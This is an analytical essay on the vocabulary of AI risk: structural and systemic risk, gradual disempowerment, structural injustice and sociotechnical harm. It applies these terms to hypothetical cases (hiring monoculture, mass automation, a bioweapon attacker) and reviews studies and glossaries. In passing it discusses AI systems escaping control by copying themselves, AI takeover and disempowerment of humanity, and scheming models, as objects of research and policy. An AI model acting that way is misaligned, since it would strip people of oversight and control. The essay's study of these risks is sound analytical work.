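The term "structural risk" applies if employers' incentives lead them to the same model. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's theoretical model, two companies each choose between their own ranking of candidates and a more accurate shared one. Each company can be better off with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet the workers they hire may be weaker overall than if both had used their own rankings, because two separate rankings contain more information than one.

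Changing one AI system may not prevent a harm. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested hiring systems in which several AI agents work together. Demographic disparities remained after the researchers removed the biased agent, and using a mixture of models didn't eliminate them. This resembles Google DeepMind's condition that changing one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm.

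The rejections are not a systemic risk in the stability sense, because employers still fill their jobs. A software failure that stopped all ten employers from hiring in the same week would be closer to one. Researchers do call these rejections "systemic", but they mean that people can see the pattern only by looking at many employers at once. This is a fourth sense of the word, in addition to the three that already cause confusion.

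The EU AI Act's sense of "systemic risk" probably does not apply here. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a small model that scores games is not such a model. Bommasani and colleagues think that hiring systems like this one probably fall under the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" AI.

If the employers used one of the most advanced language models, the answer would depend on whether such models make the problem significantly worse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make mistakes that are more alike, even when the models come from different companies. This is some evidence that shared rejection gets worse as models advance, but more accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so the overall effect is unclear.

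Structural injustice depends on who the rejected people are. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold that American regulators usually use. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of positions. Those positions received about a quarter of applications from Black applicants.

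*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) treats monoculture as a "bottleneck" that can lock people out of many opportunities at once, whatever group they belong to. This is close to Young's concern with deprivation. But if the 100 people in the example had nothing in common except an unlucky score, it would be harder to show that social processes had put them under threat as a group. They would still have suffered an allocative harm, which Shelby and colleagues list as a type of sociotechnical harm.

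### When AI replaces half of a country's workers

Suppose companies in one country use AI to replace half of the country's workers over ten years. Nearly every term can apply to this, but an investigator would measure different things depending on which term they used.

- **Structural risk:** whether competition forced companies to automate. The investigator could check whether companies that kept their staff lost customers to those that didn't.
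- **Systemic risk (stability sense):** whether losses spread. The figures to collect include how many laid-off workers stop repaying their loans, how much capital the banks have, and how many companies depend on the same AI provider.
- **Systemic risk (EU AI Act sense):** how much the newest models add. The investigator could give old and new models the same work and estimate how many more jobs the new ones could replace.
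- **Systemic risk (deployment sense):** how employment and wages change as AI spreads, broken down by occupation and age.
- **Gradual disempowerment:** whether people keep their influence. Useful evidence would include whether strikes still win concessions and how much of the government's revenue still comes from wages.
- **Structural injustice:** which groups face poverty or domination, who benefits, and who had the power to prevent it.
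- **Sociotechnical harm:** what particular people lost, and which social conditions contributed. As in the coal study, the investigator could compare workplaces that use the same technology but organize the work differently.

Much of the evidence so far is about the deployment sense. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online labour platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%. Most research estimates which jobs AI *could* affect, because there is little data on how much each occupation uses it. The figures for writers don't show whether their clients felt forced to switch to AI, or whether writers now have less political influence.

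Bengio and colleagues report that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of companies. They also cite a study forecasting that AI will boost growth more than twice as much in rich countries as in poor ones. These forecasts of who might gain are relevant to structural injustice, but calling the result unjust would need a further argument.

A company that makes advanced models might also consider the job losses. In an example of a company safety framework, METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, includes "economic security" and "concentration of power" among the risks to review. Whether the job losses met the Act's definition would still depend on what the newest models added.

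Some of the measurements could also worsen while others stayed the same. If a tax on AI companies paid every laid-off worker their old wage, people would keep repaying their loans and nobody would fall into poverty. But employment would still have halved, and people would depend on the government in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear. A critic could call that dependence unjust because it exposes people to domination.

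### One attacker and a biological weapon

Finally, suppose one person uses a frontier model (one of the most advanced available) to help build a biological weapon. For a company that has signed the Code of Practice, this is the clearest of the three cases, because CSET notes that signatories must always assess biological threats. The case also fits the AI Act's definition, as Hacker and colleagues read it, if the newest models help attackers significantly more than older ones do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

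The other terms fit poorly. The attack doesn't require widespread use of AI, since one user is enough. It isn't gradual disempowerment, because nobody has replaced human workers or voters. Structural injustice would be an odd name for a wrong with an obvious culprit. If an outbreak followed and killed mostly people in crowded, badly built housing, the housing could be a structural injustice, but one that existed before the attack.

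Whether the attack counts as a structural risk depends on the definition. Google DeepMind's definition excludes harm that somebody intends. Clarke and Whittlestone would allow an investigator to look for structural causes of any risk, such as a race that led the developer to release its model with weak safeguards. The attack could also become a systemic risk in the stability sense if the outbreak overwhelmed hospitals and shortages then spread through the economy.

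Uuk and colleagues pooled several of these terms in their search, and their taxonomy of systemic risks includes large-scale discrimination, labour market disruption and the use of AI to make biological weapons more effective. Someone who knew only that an event fell under this taxonomy wouldn't know whether to investigate employers, wages or a laboratory.

| Meaning | Shared hiring model | Replacement of half the workers | Attacker with a biological weapon |
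|---|---|---|---|
| Structural risk | Yes, if incentives push employers toward the same model | Yes, if competition pushes companies to automate | Poor fit, because somebody intends the harm; a race may still have weakened safeguards |
| Systemic risk (stability sense) | No, because employers keep filling jobs | Only if the losses spread, for example through unpaid loans | Only if the outbreak causes failures across hospitals or other systems |
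| Systemic risk (EU AI Act sense) | Doubtful; the most advanced models would have to make the problem significantly worse | Possibly, if the newest models can replace many more workers than older ones | Yes, because it is a specified risk in the Code |
| Systemic risk (deployment sense) | Yes, if the harm comes from widespread use of highly capable AI | Yes, because the job losses come from widespread use | No, because one user is enough |
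| Gradual disempowerment | Not by itself, because employers still need workers | Yes, if people lose influence along with their jobs | No, because AI has not replaced people's participation in society |
| Structural injustice | Yes, if the rejections help put a group at risk of deprivation | Yes, if some groups face poverty or domination while others gain | No, because the wrong is one person's crime |
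| Sociotechnical harm | Yes, because people lose opportunities through the model and the way employers use it | Yes, because people lose work through AI and companies' decisions about it | Only in the loose sense that the attacker's motives and materials also contribute, and only if the attack happens |

### What makes an event count

The terms can describe the same event for different reasons. All seven meanings can apply to the job losses, for example, but each depends on a different feature of the case. One way to find that feature is to change a single detail and see which terms stop applying.

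Suppose the ten employers had used the shared model only because a law required it. The same people would lose the same jobs, but competition would no longer explain why, so the term "structural risk" would fit less well. Or suppose that everyone the model wrongly rejected was a wealthy retiree who wanted a job to keep busy. They would still have lost an opportunity, but the rejections wouldn't threaten them with deprivation, so it would be hard to call that a structural injustice.

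The same method applies to the example of the attacker. If a ten-year-old model gave just as much help with the weapon, the attack would be just as deadly, but the risk would no longer be systemic in the EU AI Act's sense.

### Which terms can replace each other?

Some swaps are safe if the writer keeps to a suitable context.

- **Structural risk and systemic risk (deployment sense)** are interchangeable when competition causes harm *by* spreading AI through the economy, as it may with job losses. They are not interchangeable for the blackout in which a race shortened one model's tests, since that harm didn't need widespread use. Nor are they for people who stop thinking critically because chatbots are convenient, which could happen without any race.
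- **Gradual disempowerment** can usually give way to "structural risk" in a general discussion of AI safety, because Google DeepMind's paper includes it as an example. The reverse swap fails, just as a dog is an animal but most animals are not dogs. Accidental nuclear escalation, for instance, can be a structural risk without being gradual.
- **Systemic risk (deployment sense) and sociotechnical harm** can stand in for each other in a first search for literature on topics such as unemployment. In an analysis, the first is something that might happen and the second is something that has happened.
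- **Structural injustice and sociotechnical harm** can both describe the losses of people whom an unfair lending or hiring system has already hurt. But Sandy's housing problem is an injustice with no AI in it, and a navigation app that sends a wealthy driver into a lake does harm without any structural injustice.

Swapping other terms is likely to mislead people in almost any context. "Structural risk" and "structural injustice" differ because a structural risk, such as an arms race, could endanger everyone equally, and a structural injustice can be a present fact instead of a future danger. Gradual disempowerment also differs from systemic risk in the stability sense, because it can happen without a breakdown.

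The three senses of "systemic risk" should never be used interchangeably in a law, a contract or a company's safety plan, because the company would look for different risks under each one.

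## Which disagreements about causes and victims remain without the words?

Clear definitions tell a company which risks to look for, but they don't settle who should deal with those risks. Take the imaginary country where companies used AI to replace half of all workers in ten years. Suppose that economists, activists and AI researchers meet to discuss it, and that they ban all five terms, as in Chalmers's elimination test. They can still describe who lost which job, what happened to wages and where the government now gets its money. Even if they agree on all of that, they might disagree about four questions:

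- Could any company or government have prevented this?
- Did AI create the danger, or did it extend power that some people already had?
- Did everyone lose, or mainly people who were already badly off?
- Should governments deal with harms that people already suffer before they deal with losses that might be permanent?

The original disagreement was not just verbal, because these questions contain no banned terms and settling them would leave people much less to argue about.

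### Could anyone have prevented it?

Every company in the country might have automated for fear of losing customers to its competitors, and all of them might regret the result. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, a forum post that builds on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, calls such an outcome "a bad equilibrium that no participant wanted". Google DeepMind's definition of structural risk centers on such outcomes.

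The opposing view is that people create the incentives. Governments write tax and labour laws, and companies lobby those governments. McKeown would call the job losses avoidable if powerful agents could have foreseen and remedied them but didn't. Deepak P. is suspicious of the enthusiasm for AI safety among the heads of large technology companies, and takes it as a sign that AI safety doesn't threaten their dominance.

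Both sides can be partly right, because a single company may be powerless while a government could bind all the companies at once. It is harder to tell whether the companies are trapped in the arrangement or benefiting from it, and an example with invented figures shows how one might do so.

Suppose ten companies each earn $10 million a year. A company would earn $15 million if it were the only one to automate, and $2 million if it were the only one not to. Each company therefore does better by automating, whatever it expects the others to do. If all ten automate, the workers lose the same jobs whether profits rise or fall. If competition pushes prices down so far that each company earns $8 million, the companies have made themselves worse off too, and all of them would gain from a rule against automating. If each earns $14 million instead, they have gained at their workers' expense and have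 a reason to fight such a rule.

An investigator could therefore look at how companies reacted when a government proposed a rule for the whole industry. Opposition would be evidence that they benefit, but a company trapped by competition might also oppose a rule that didn't apply to its foreign competitors. The investigator could also check whether companies that delayed automation lost customers.

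If the companies are trapped by competition, fining one would mostly help its competitors, and the remedy is a common rule or, across borders, a treaty. If they are profiting, it makes more sense to tax the gains, limit lobbying and hold the companies liable. Even with perfect evidence, two people could agree that a company had the power to save the jobs and still disagree about whether it owed that to its workers.

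### Does AI create the danger?

One answer is that people in every society, however unequal, have had some protection because rulers and employers needed them, and that AI removes this protection. If so, even a perfectly equal society would be in danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, finds the paper's application of this point to culture especially persuasive.

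The other answer is that unequal power came first. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) discusses researchers who hope to reduce undernutrition with an algorithm. The real causes of undernutrition may be how donors allocate money and food to food banks, poverty among the people who go hungry, or industrial farming. An algorithm could help to expose such causes, but the paper argues that the algorithm should "take a back seat" to social change. The same reasoning applies to the job losses. AI made the workers unnecessary, but existing ownership rules determined who received the money those workers used to earn.

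Comparing two hypothetical countries with the same AI helps separate the two answers. In one, a few families own all the companies, and in the other, every citizen owns an equal share. If unequal ownership is the main cause, people in the second country should keep both their income and their influence. If AI is the main cause, people in the second country will also lose influence, because companies that let AI make the decisions will outcompete the rest, and millions of small shareholders will struggle to supervise those companies.

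No such pair of countries exists, but researchers could compare companies that use similar AI but have different owners, as the coal study compared two ways of organizing the same machines. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rougher comparison.

The two causes could also work together. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider AI systems that act with less and less human direction. They describe one future in which all humans lose power, and another in which power concentrates further in a "coding elite" that controls the algorithms and, in their view, already has extreme power. Present inequality could then determine who gets to use AI first, and AI could widen those people's lead until they too lose control of it.

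Even if AI and existing power both contribute, people can disagree about which to tackle first. Someone who blames AI will want to slow it down or reserve important roles for people, and will doubt that sharing out company ownership is enough. Those who blame existing power will want to change ownership. They will point out that the same people would stay in charge if AI were slower, or if it followed instructions perfectly, because perfectly obedient AI helps whoever already gives the orders.

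### Everyone, or people who were already badly off?

Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to be "global and permanent". Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, explains what it would mean for humanity as a whole to lose. He calls this disenfranchisement. Humans would no longer influence how civilization develops, whether through democratic votes or the whims of a single dictator, so even the richest person alive would lose.

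In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) object to how AI safety talks about humanity. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern Western idea of "the human" treats the white bourgeois man as if he stood for everybody. A field that sets out to protect "humanity" might then overlook harm to Black people because that harm doesn't look like harm to humanity.

They tested this on 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts and found 2,182 on AI safety. Of these, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. About 11% of the safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

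These figures depend heavily on how Silva and Oduro defined the fields. Their rules classified research on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treated the bias mainly as a safety problem for the most advanced models. They acknowledge that this makes part of the result true by construction. They regard three other measures as independent of the rules, but one of these is the number of safety papers that mention race, and the rules had already classified many papers that mention race as ethics.

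A separate measure is more convincing. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that focused on race and recorded the kind of language each abstract used for the harm. Only three described it in terms of safety. The rest included papers on toxic-language filters, which can harm speakers of African American English. Developers use these filters to make AI safer, so one might expect a safety researcher to care when the filters harm people.

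But 37% of the safety papers didn't describe a harm of any kind, and only 28 papers dealt mainly with control, scheming AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of this research is about how models work and how to attack or train them, and it rarely mentions victims. The lack of references to race is therefore weak evidence that the researchers had other victims in mind. The omission could still cause harm, because a team that never thinks about dialect won't test for it.

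### Can people lose influence they never had?

"Loss of human influence" also seems to assume that humans have influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar objection to "loss of control", which is that people never had control and so cannot lose it. The objection is strong in politics. For example, a migrant who picks fruit in the imaginary country can't vote, owns no shares and has no say over what the farm grows, so she would have no influence to lose if AI took over the government.

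Chin and colleagues reply that control comes in degrees and depends on who has it and at what level. They define control as the ability to set goals one could plausibly attain and to achieve them reliably. The fruit picker can't set farm policy, but she can decide to save for her daughter's schooling or leave for another farm if the pay is bad.

Bales distinguishes disenfranchisement from domination, in which AI has illegitimate power over people, and from incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter. He was writing about AI systems that seize power, but a slow change could incapacitate someone too. If machines learn to pick fruit, the migrant loses her wage and her only bargaining power, the threat to leave, but a measure of political influence would show almost no change.

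So her position could get much worse, but that doesn't necessarily give her a good reason to defend the present order. Someone with very little say might reasonably prefer a risky change to keeping things as they are. Bales also distinguishes a cruel dictator's loss of control from the loss of democratic control.

Evidence about who loses what, and when, would narrow this disagreement. For example, wages and bargaining power might fall first among people like the fruit picker, then among office workers, while the owners of AI companies gain influence. Both sides would be right, but about different decades, if the owners later lost that influence too.

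The two answers call for different safeguards. A law requiring humans to make all major decisions would preserve humanity's influence, but ten billionaires could make all those decisions and leave the fruit picker with no influence. A program that gave displaced migrants an income and a vote would help her directly, but it wouldn't stop AI from taking over decisions that voters used to make.

### Present harm or possible irreversible loss?

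In 2023 *Nature*'s editors told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a response to the editorial, notes that the possibility of human extinction had by then come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street.

The case for starting with present harms is that the victims exist and governments can check whether a remedy has helped them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that catastrophe in the near term is improbable, because after 60 years nobody has seen AI that improves itself recursively or is strategically misaligned, while AI already displaces workers and concentrates power. This argument gets weaker as AI improves, because it depends on what AI could do in 2025.

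A better argument, which doesn't depend on any forecast, is the worry that Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe as one of "deferred justice" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. If equality is postponed until nobody fears a future catastrophe, it may never come, because there will always be another one to fear.

The argument for addressing irreversible losses first is that delay does more harm. A government that neglects unfair lending for ten years can still compensate people afterwards, but it can't reverse a permanent loss of human influence. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that other issues cease to matter once everyone is extinct. The opposing argument is that many present harms are also permanent for the people who suffer them. Silva and Oduro mention a health algorithm that referred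 too few Black patients for care, and fixing the software can't give back the years that a patient has lost.

Suppose one program would certainly save 1,000 people from serious harm this year. Another would reduce the chance of a disaster that harms 10 million people by 0.01 percentage points, which also spares 1,000 people on average. If the true reduction is ten times smaller, the second program spares 100 people on average, and if it is ten times larger, it spares 10,000. Nobody can currently estimate such a reduction accurately enough to rule out either case. Better forecasts would help, but they wouldn't settle whether to favor the people who are worst off now, or how much it should matter that the disaster is permanent.

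Whether one concern crowds out the other is also a factual question. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the "distraction" argument into parts. A critic who claims that talk of extinction distracts people through hype, for instance, has to show that the hype exists, that the talk causes it, and that it diverts attention from present harms. They point out that many people who worry about extinction also worry about present harms, which strengthens the case for regulation now.

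In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. People read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophic-risk headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them much more.

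That is good evidence about readers of headlines but, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, not about ministers and funders. A research agency can't spend the same money on two problems, even if a voter can worry about both. In Silva and Oduro's counts, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year between 2020 and 2025 at the conferences they studied, while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Ethics research grew at about the same pace as the conferences, which suggests that safety research didn't push it out. We can't tell from these numbers whether it would have grown faster without the competition.

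Some people reject the choice between existential risk and immediate harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article from 2024, says that neither doomsday scenarios nor the usual lists of immediate harms describe well what AI could do to the global South. It questions why rich countries rank existential risk first, though it doesn't dismiss that risk. Bristow and colleagues suggest that governments avoid the choice by giving different teams responsibility for different concerns. This works for anything a government can do in parallel, but someone still has to decide how much money each team gets.

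### Do the two fields talk to each other?

Many people expect AI safety and AI ethics researchers to give opposite answers to these questions. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how much the two fields engage with each other in print, using 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from that field's two largest conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

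A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the papers and scored each one from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measured how seriously a paper discussed the other field's positions, and integration measured how far it combined the concerns of both fields. Scores of 1 and 2 counted as low. The researchers left out 19 papers because they couldn't get the full text.

| Type of paper | Engagement | Integration | Number of papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
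|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4% of all papers) | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. They measured their agreement with it using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if they found those reasons persuasive. Agreement then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are not an independent check because the model's reasons had influenced the revised scores.

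The sample also included only 100 randomly chosen papers that the model had classified as disengaged. If the model misclassified 3% of all disengaged papers, about 100 papers would move to other categories, which is more than the 59 it classified as bridging. It would still be true that most papers don't engage with the other field, but the number of bridging papers might be wrong.

"Disengagement" sounds worse than it is. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers mention the other field, but mostly too briefly to count as engagement. Many papers have no reason to say more. For example, a paper that measures errors in speech recognition doesn't need to discuss loss of control. The study has no comparison with other neighboring fields, so it is hard to say whether 95.4% disengagement is unusually high. Open hostility appears in under 1% of these papers, although ethics papers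 are about four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright.

### Different words, same belief?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of AI ethics and AI safety papers. They found "injustice" almost only in the ethics papers and "catastrophic" almost only in the safety papers. This difference in vocabulary doesn't prove that the researchers believe different things. Someone who studies biased hiring might think human extinction quite likely but lack the expertise to write about it.

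People can also use different vocabularies to make the same point, for example that a test may not measure what its users think it measures. One ethics paper criticizes many benchmarks for lacking a clear definition of what they measure. One safety paper finds that a tool for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true might instead be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation.

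Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the 163 papers outside the disengaged group more closely. Those that discuss races between developers mostly agree that competition weakens safety precautions, but they disagree about whether companies and states could make a credible agreement to stop, which is a version of the question about blame. A language model did this part of the analysis too, and nobody checked it independently.

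Some of the conflicts they describe are over remedies. Methods that reduce toxic speech can make a model treat marginalized groups worse. Restricting access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) makes misuse harder but leaves more power with the company that owns the model. A regulator would still face that choice if it set up two teams, because a company either releases the weights or doesn't.

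Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the selected papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

The separation looks less complete in their other figures. They found that 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record, although one keyword from the other field's list could be enough for that. They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and concluded that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore seems to arise because a few people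 write papers with many others, as is common in research.

Roytburg and Miller say that co-authorship measures collaboration and not every exchange of ideas. Co-authorship is an even weaker guide to belief, since people tend to write with colleagues who work nearby. *Why They Disagree* (2025) examines beliefs more directly by breaking down what speakers say about AI risk into chains of reasoning. For example, six speakers argued that complacency and denial delay AI safety, and one argued that speculation obscures present harms. So few speakers can't represent whole fields, but the paper at least records their reasons.

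### More than two camps

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they treat safety and ethics as separate groups to keep their data manageable. Bristow and colleagues warn against dividing the researchers themselves this way. They trace much of the recent tension to the publication in March 2023 of an open letter calling for AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but other researchers trying to limit the harm from AI criticized it for concentrating on speculative risks.

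Bristow and colleagues nevertheless find that people on both sides worry about competitive pressure, think technology companies usually don't take ethics seriously enough, and support many of the same policies. Some groups, such as open-source developers, security professionals and many people outside the West, fit neither side. Political and demographic differences also cut across the division.

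Bristow and colleagues think one of the main real differences is over how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect this to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. These are generalizations too, and Bristow and colleagues support them more with argument than with measurement. The difference also matters less for some dangers than for others. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI to escape human control, so someone who thinks escape is impossible could still accept the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, or could reject it for Jedlička's reason, that people would resist.

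If each of the four questions about the imaginary country has two possible answers, there are sixteen combinations, and the stereotypes describe only two. Krueger, for example, fears for humanity as a whole and also blames developers for taking reckless risks. Someone else might think that existing inequality is the main cause of the danger and that the resulting loss could be permanent. A survey could ask researchers the four questions in plain words before asking which field they belong to. That would show how well the name of a researcher's field predicts what they believe, which word counts and lists of co-authors cannot show.

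## Have shared glossaries solved the problem?

A survey can avoid the five terms, but laws and research papers will keep using them. Several governments and research groups have published shared glossaries, but the best-known ones have not solved the problem, mainly because they leave the five terms out.

### What the main projects define

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *Joint TTC Roadmap* (2022) called for a shared understanding of basic AI terms, to help officials in the EU and the United States write standards and decide who is responsible for what. In 2023 the Council published its *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, which had 65 terms. Its experts considered whether each term was essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI. But they postponed any term that EU or U.S. lawmakers were still defining, and the 41 postponed terms included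 "risk" and "harm".

The second edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* added 13 terms and amended 24 in 2024, but it still did not include "risk" or "harm". It took a definition of "deep fake" from the EU's AI Act, which also defines "risk".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a much longer list, with 511 defined terms. Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues started building it in early 2022 from standards, textbooks, research papers and dictionaries, and describe the process in *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (2023). The OECD has worked on the narrower question of what counts as an "AI incident" or an "AI hazard". The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database that sorts risks from dozens of published frameworks into common categories.

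| Project | Are any of the five terms defined? | Closest entries | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council | No | "Socio-technical system" and "systemic bias" | Experts from NIST, the European Commission and outside organizations |
| Atherton and colleagues (NIST) | No | "Socio-technical system", "systemic bias", "harms of allocation" and "harms of representation" | NIST staff and outside co-authors, who collected published definitions |
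| OECD | No | "AI incident" and "AI hazard" | The OECD, advised by a group of experts |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | No definitions of its own | Categories for competitive dynamics and for loss of human agency | Researchers who sorted other people's lists of risks |

The International AI Safety Report's glossary does better on one term, "systemic risks", which it defines in the deployment sense. But it explains the Report's own vocabulary and does not cover the other senses.

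Some of the missing ideas appear under other names. NIST's list has entries for harms of allocation and of representation, which are two of the five types of sociotechnical harm that Shelby and colleagues describe. Its entry for "systemic bias" is close to structural injustice, though a reader who looked up "structural injustice" wouldn't find it. The entry describes institutions that favor some groups over others, which can happen without conscious prejudice when most people simply follow existing rules. Sandy's landlord would fit that description well.

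The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council started from the same definition of systemic bias and rewrote it. The final version describes harmful bias that institutions, culture and technology reinforce. The Council removed the part about ordinary people following rules, which was the part closest to Young's idea.

### Risk and harm

The missing entries for "risk" and "harm" matter because people often confuse the two. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) looked at several lists of AI risks and harms and found the words mixed up in many of them. A Microsoft list, for example, counts "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although an inadequate fail-safe hurts nobody until something goes wrong. A Google DeepMind paper on language models uses the two words interchangeably. The 2025 International AI Safety Report cited a taxonomy of harms from AIAAIC, the organization that Pownall founded,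 and called it a taxonomy of hazards.

They think the confusion can lead to misguided laws and let companies neglect people AI has already hurt. They blame the confusion partly on the lack of standard definitions. They also suspect that companies prefer to talk about risk because it makes real damage sound speculative. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence of companies' motives.

Pownall and Kanayama define risks as negative impacts that "will occur", but a risk may never come true. An old dam is a risk to the town below even if it stands for another century. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk better, by how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. That definition came out two years before Pownall and Kanayama wrote, so the lack of a definition can't fully explain the problem.

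The OECD's two terms address the same confusion. An AI incident has led to harm, while an AI hazard could plausibly lead to it. Two researchers from the Digital Safety Research Institute served as experts in the drafting. The institute says shared definitions should help countries work together while leaving each some freedom over what to include.

### One agreed definition

A glossary can handle a word with several meanings in at least four ways. The simplest is to choose one meaning and drop the others, or to merge them. In the 2023 EU-US list, for example, the experts chose the American definition of "safety" over the European one. The American definition came from an international standard, under which a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment. The European one described AI safety as preventing accidents in machine learning, much as *Concrete Problems in AI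 Safety* had.

The 2023 list at least printed the European, American and final definitions side by side. The 2024 edition prints only the final definition of each term it adds or amends, so readers can't see what the experts left out.

It is also hard to know when people have agreed. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council received 34 contributions after a public call for comments. It noted that nobody had commented on 24 of the 65 terms, and took this as evidence of "an emerging consensus". This is weak evidence, because while some of those terms may be uncontroversial, others may not have interested anyone in such a small group of contributors.

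The Philosophical Glossary of AI instead has academics and practitioners write its entries and other researchers review them. It aims to give different disciplines common working definitions for words like "intelligent" and "bias". This process probably produces more careful entries than a committee would, but regulators have no duty to adopt its definitions.

A single definition can spread widely, along with its faults. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 academic papers, selected from 896, and more than 80 official and policy documents. They found that most definitions of "AI model" and "AI system" in standards and regulations derive from the OECD's, and that the OECD's revisions made the ambiguities worse. Their review did not cover any of the five terms for harm.

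The boundary between a model and a system can affect who is held responsible for harm. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because parts of the app had drawn out the obscene replies. Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. These definitions are clearer than many older ones, but until standards bodies and lawmakers adopt them, they only add another set to those that already exist.

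### A crosswalk between vocabularies

A crosswalk is a table that matches the terms of one vocabulary to those of another, so each group can keep its own terms. One row might show that loss of control is a "systemic risk" in the EU's Code of Practice and a "malfunction" in the International AI Safety Report. A reader who knows one document can then find the right chapter in the other.

A good crosswalk also records how close each match is. The Code defines loss of control more loosely than the Report does, so "broader than" would describe that match better than "equivalent to".

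Combining loose matches between terms can make different risks look the same. Gradual disempowerment resembles passive loss of control, which is a kind of loss of control. An AI system that escapes its developer by copying itself elsewhere is also an example of loss of control. If all these relationships were treated as "the same as", slow automation and an escaped AI would be the same thing.

W3C's *AI Technology Concepts*, a vocabulary for describing AI on the web, draws on an international standard and the EU's AI Act. It puts the concepts from the Act in a separate extension. This would let a developer use the legal sense of "systemic risk" where the law applies without having to use it everywhere.

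The MIT AI Risk Repository partly maps different frameworks onto one another by grouping similar risks, but it doesn't match the meanings of their terms. Its competition category would help someone find papers on AI races without showing whether a given paper uses "structural" in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense or Google DeepMind's.

NIST's list provides definitions from which a crosswalk could be built. According to NIST's *Glossary* page, the aim is to make people aware of a term's different meanings, not to declare one correct. The list allows up to five definitions per term, and 218 of its 511 terms have at least two. "Risk" has five, including one from software engineering that covers good effects on a project as well as bad ones. The entry gives a source for each definition but doesn't explain how the five relate or when to use each one.

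### Numbered senses and a ban on the bare word

The software engineer Jeffrey Snover takes a stricter approach in *“Risk” vs. “Risk” vs. “Risk”*, a blog post about a project called the AI Rosetta Stone. Snover splits 24 common terms into 45 senses, and the project's software blocks AI agents from using any of the terms without specifying a sense. An agent that writes "oversight" has to choose between a human veto, an audit after the product is on the market, and a say for the affected communities. These senses correspond to three camps, which Snover calls Safetyists, Accelerationists and Skeptics.

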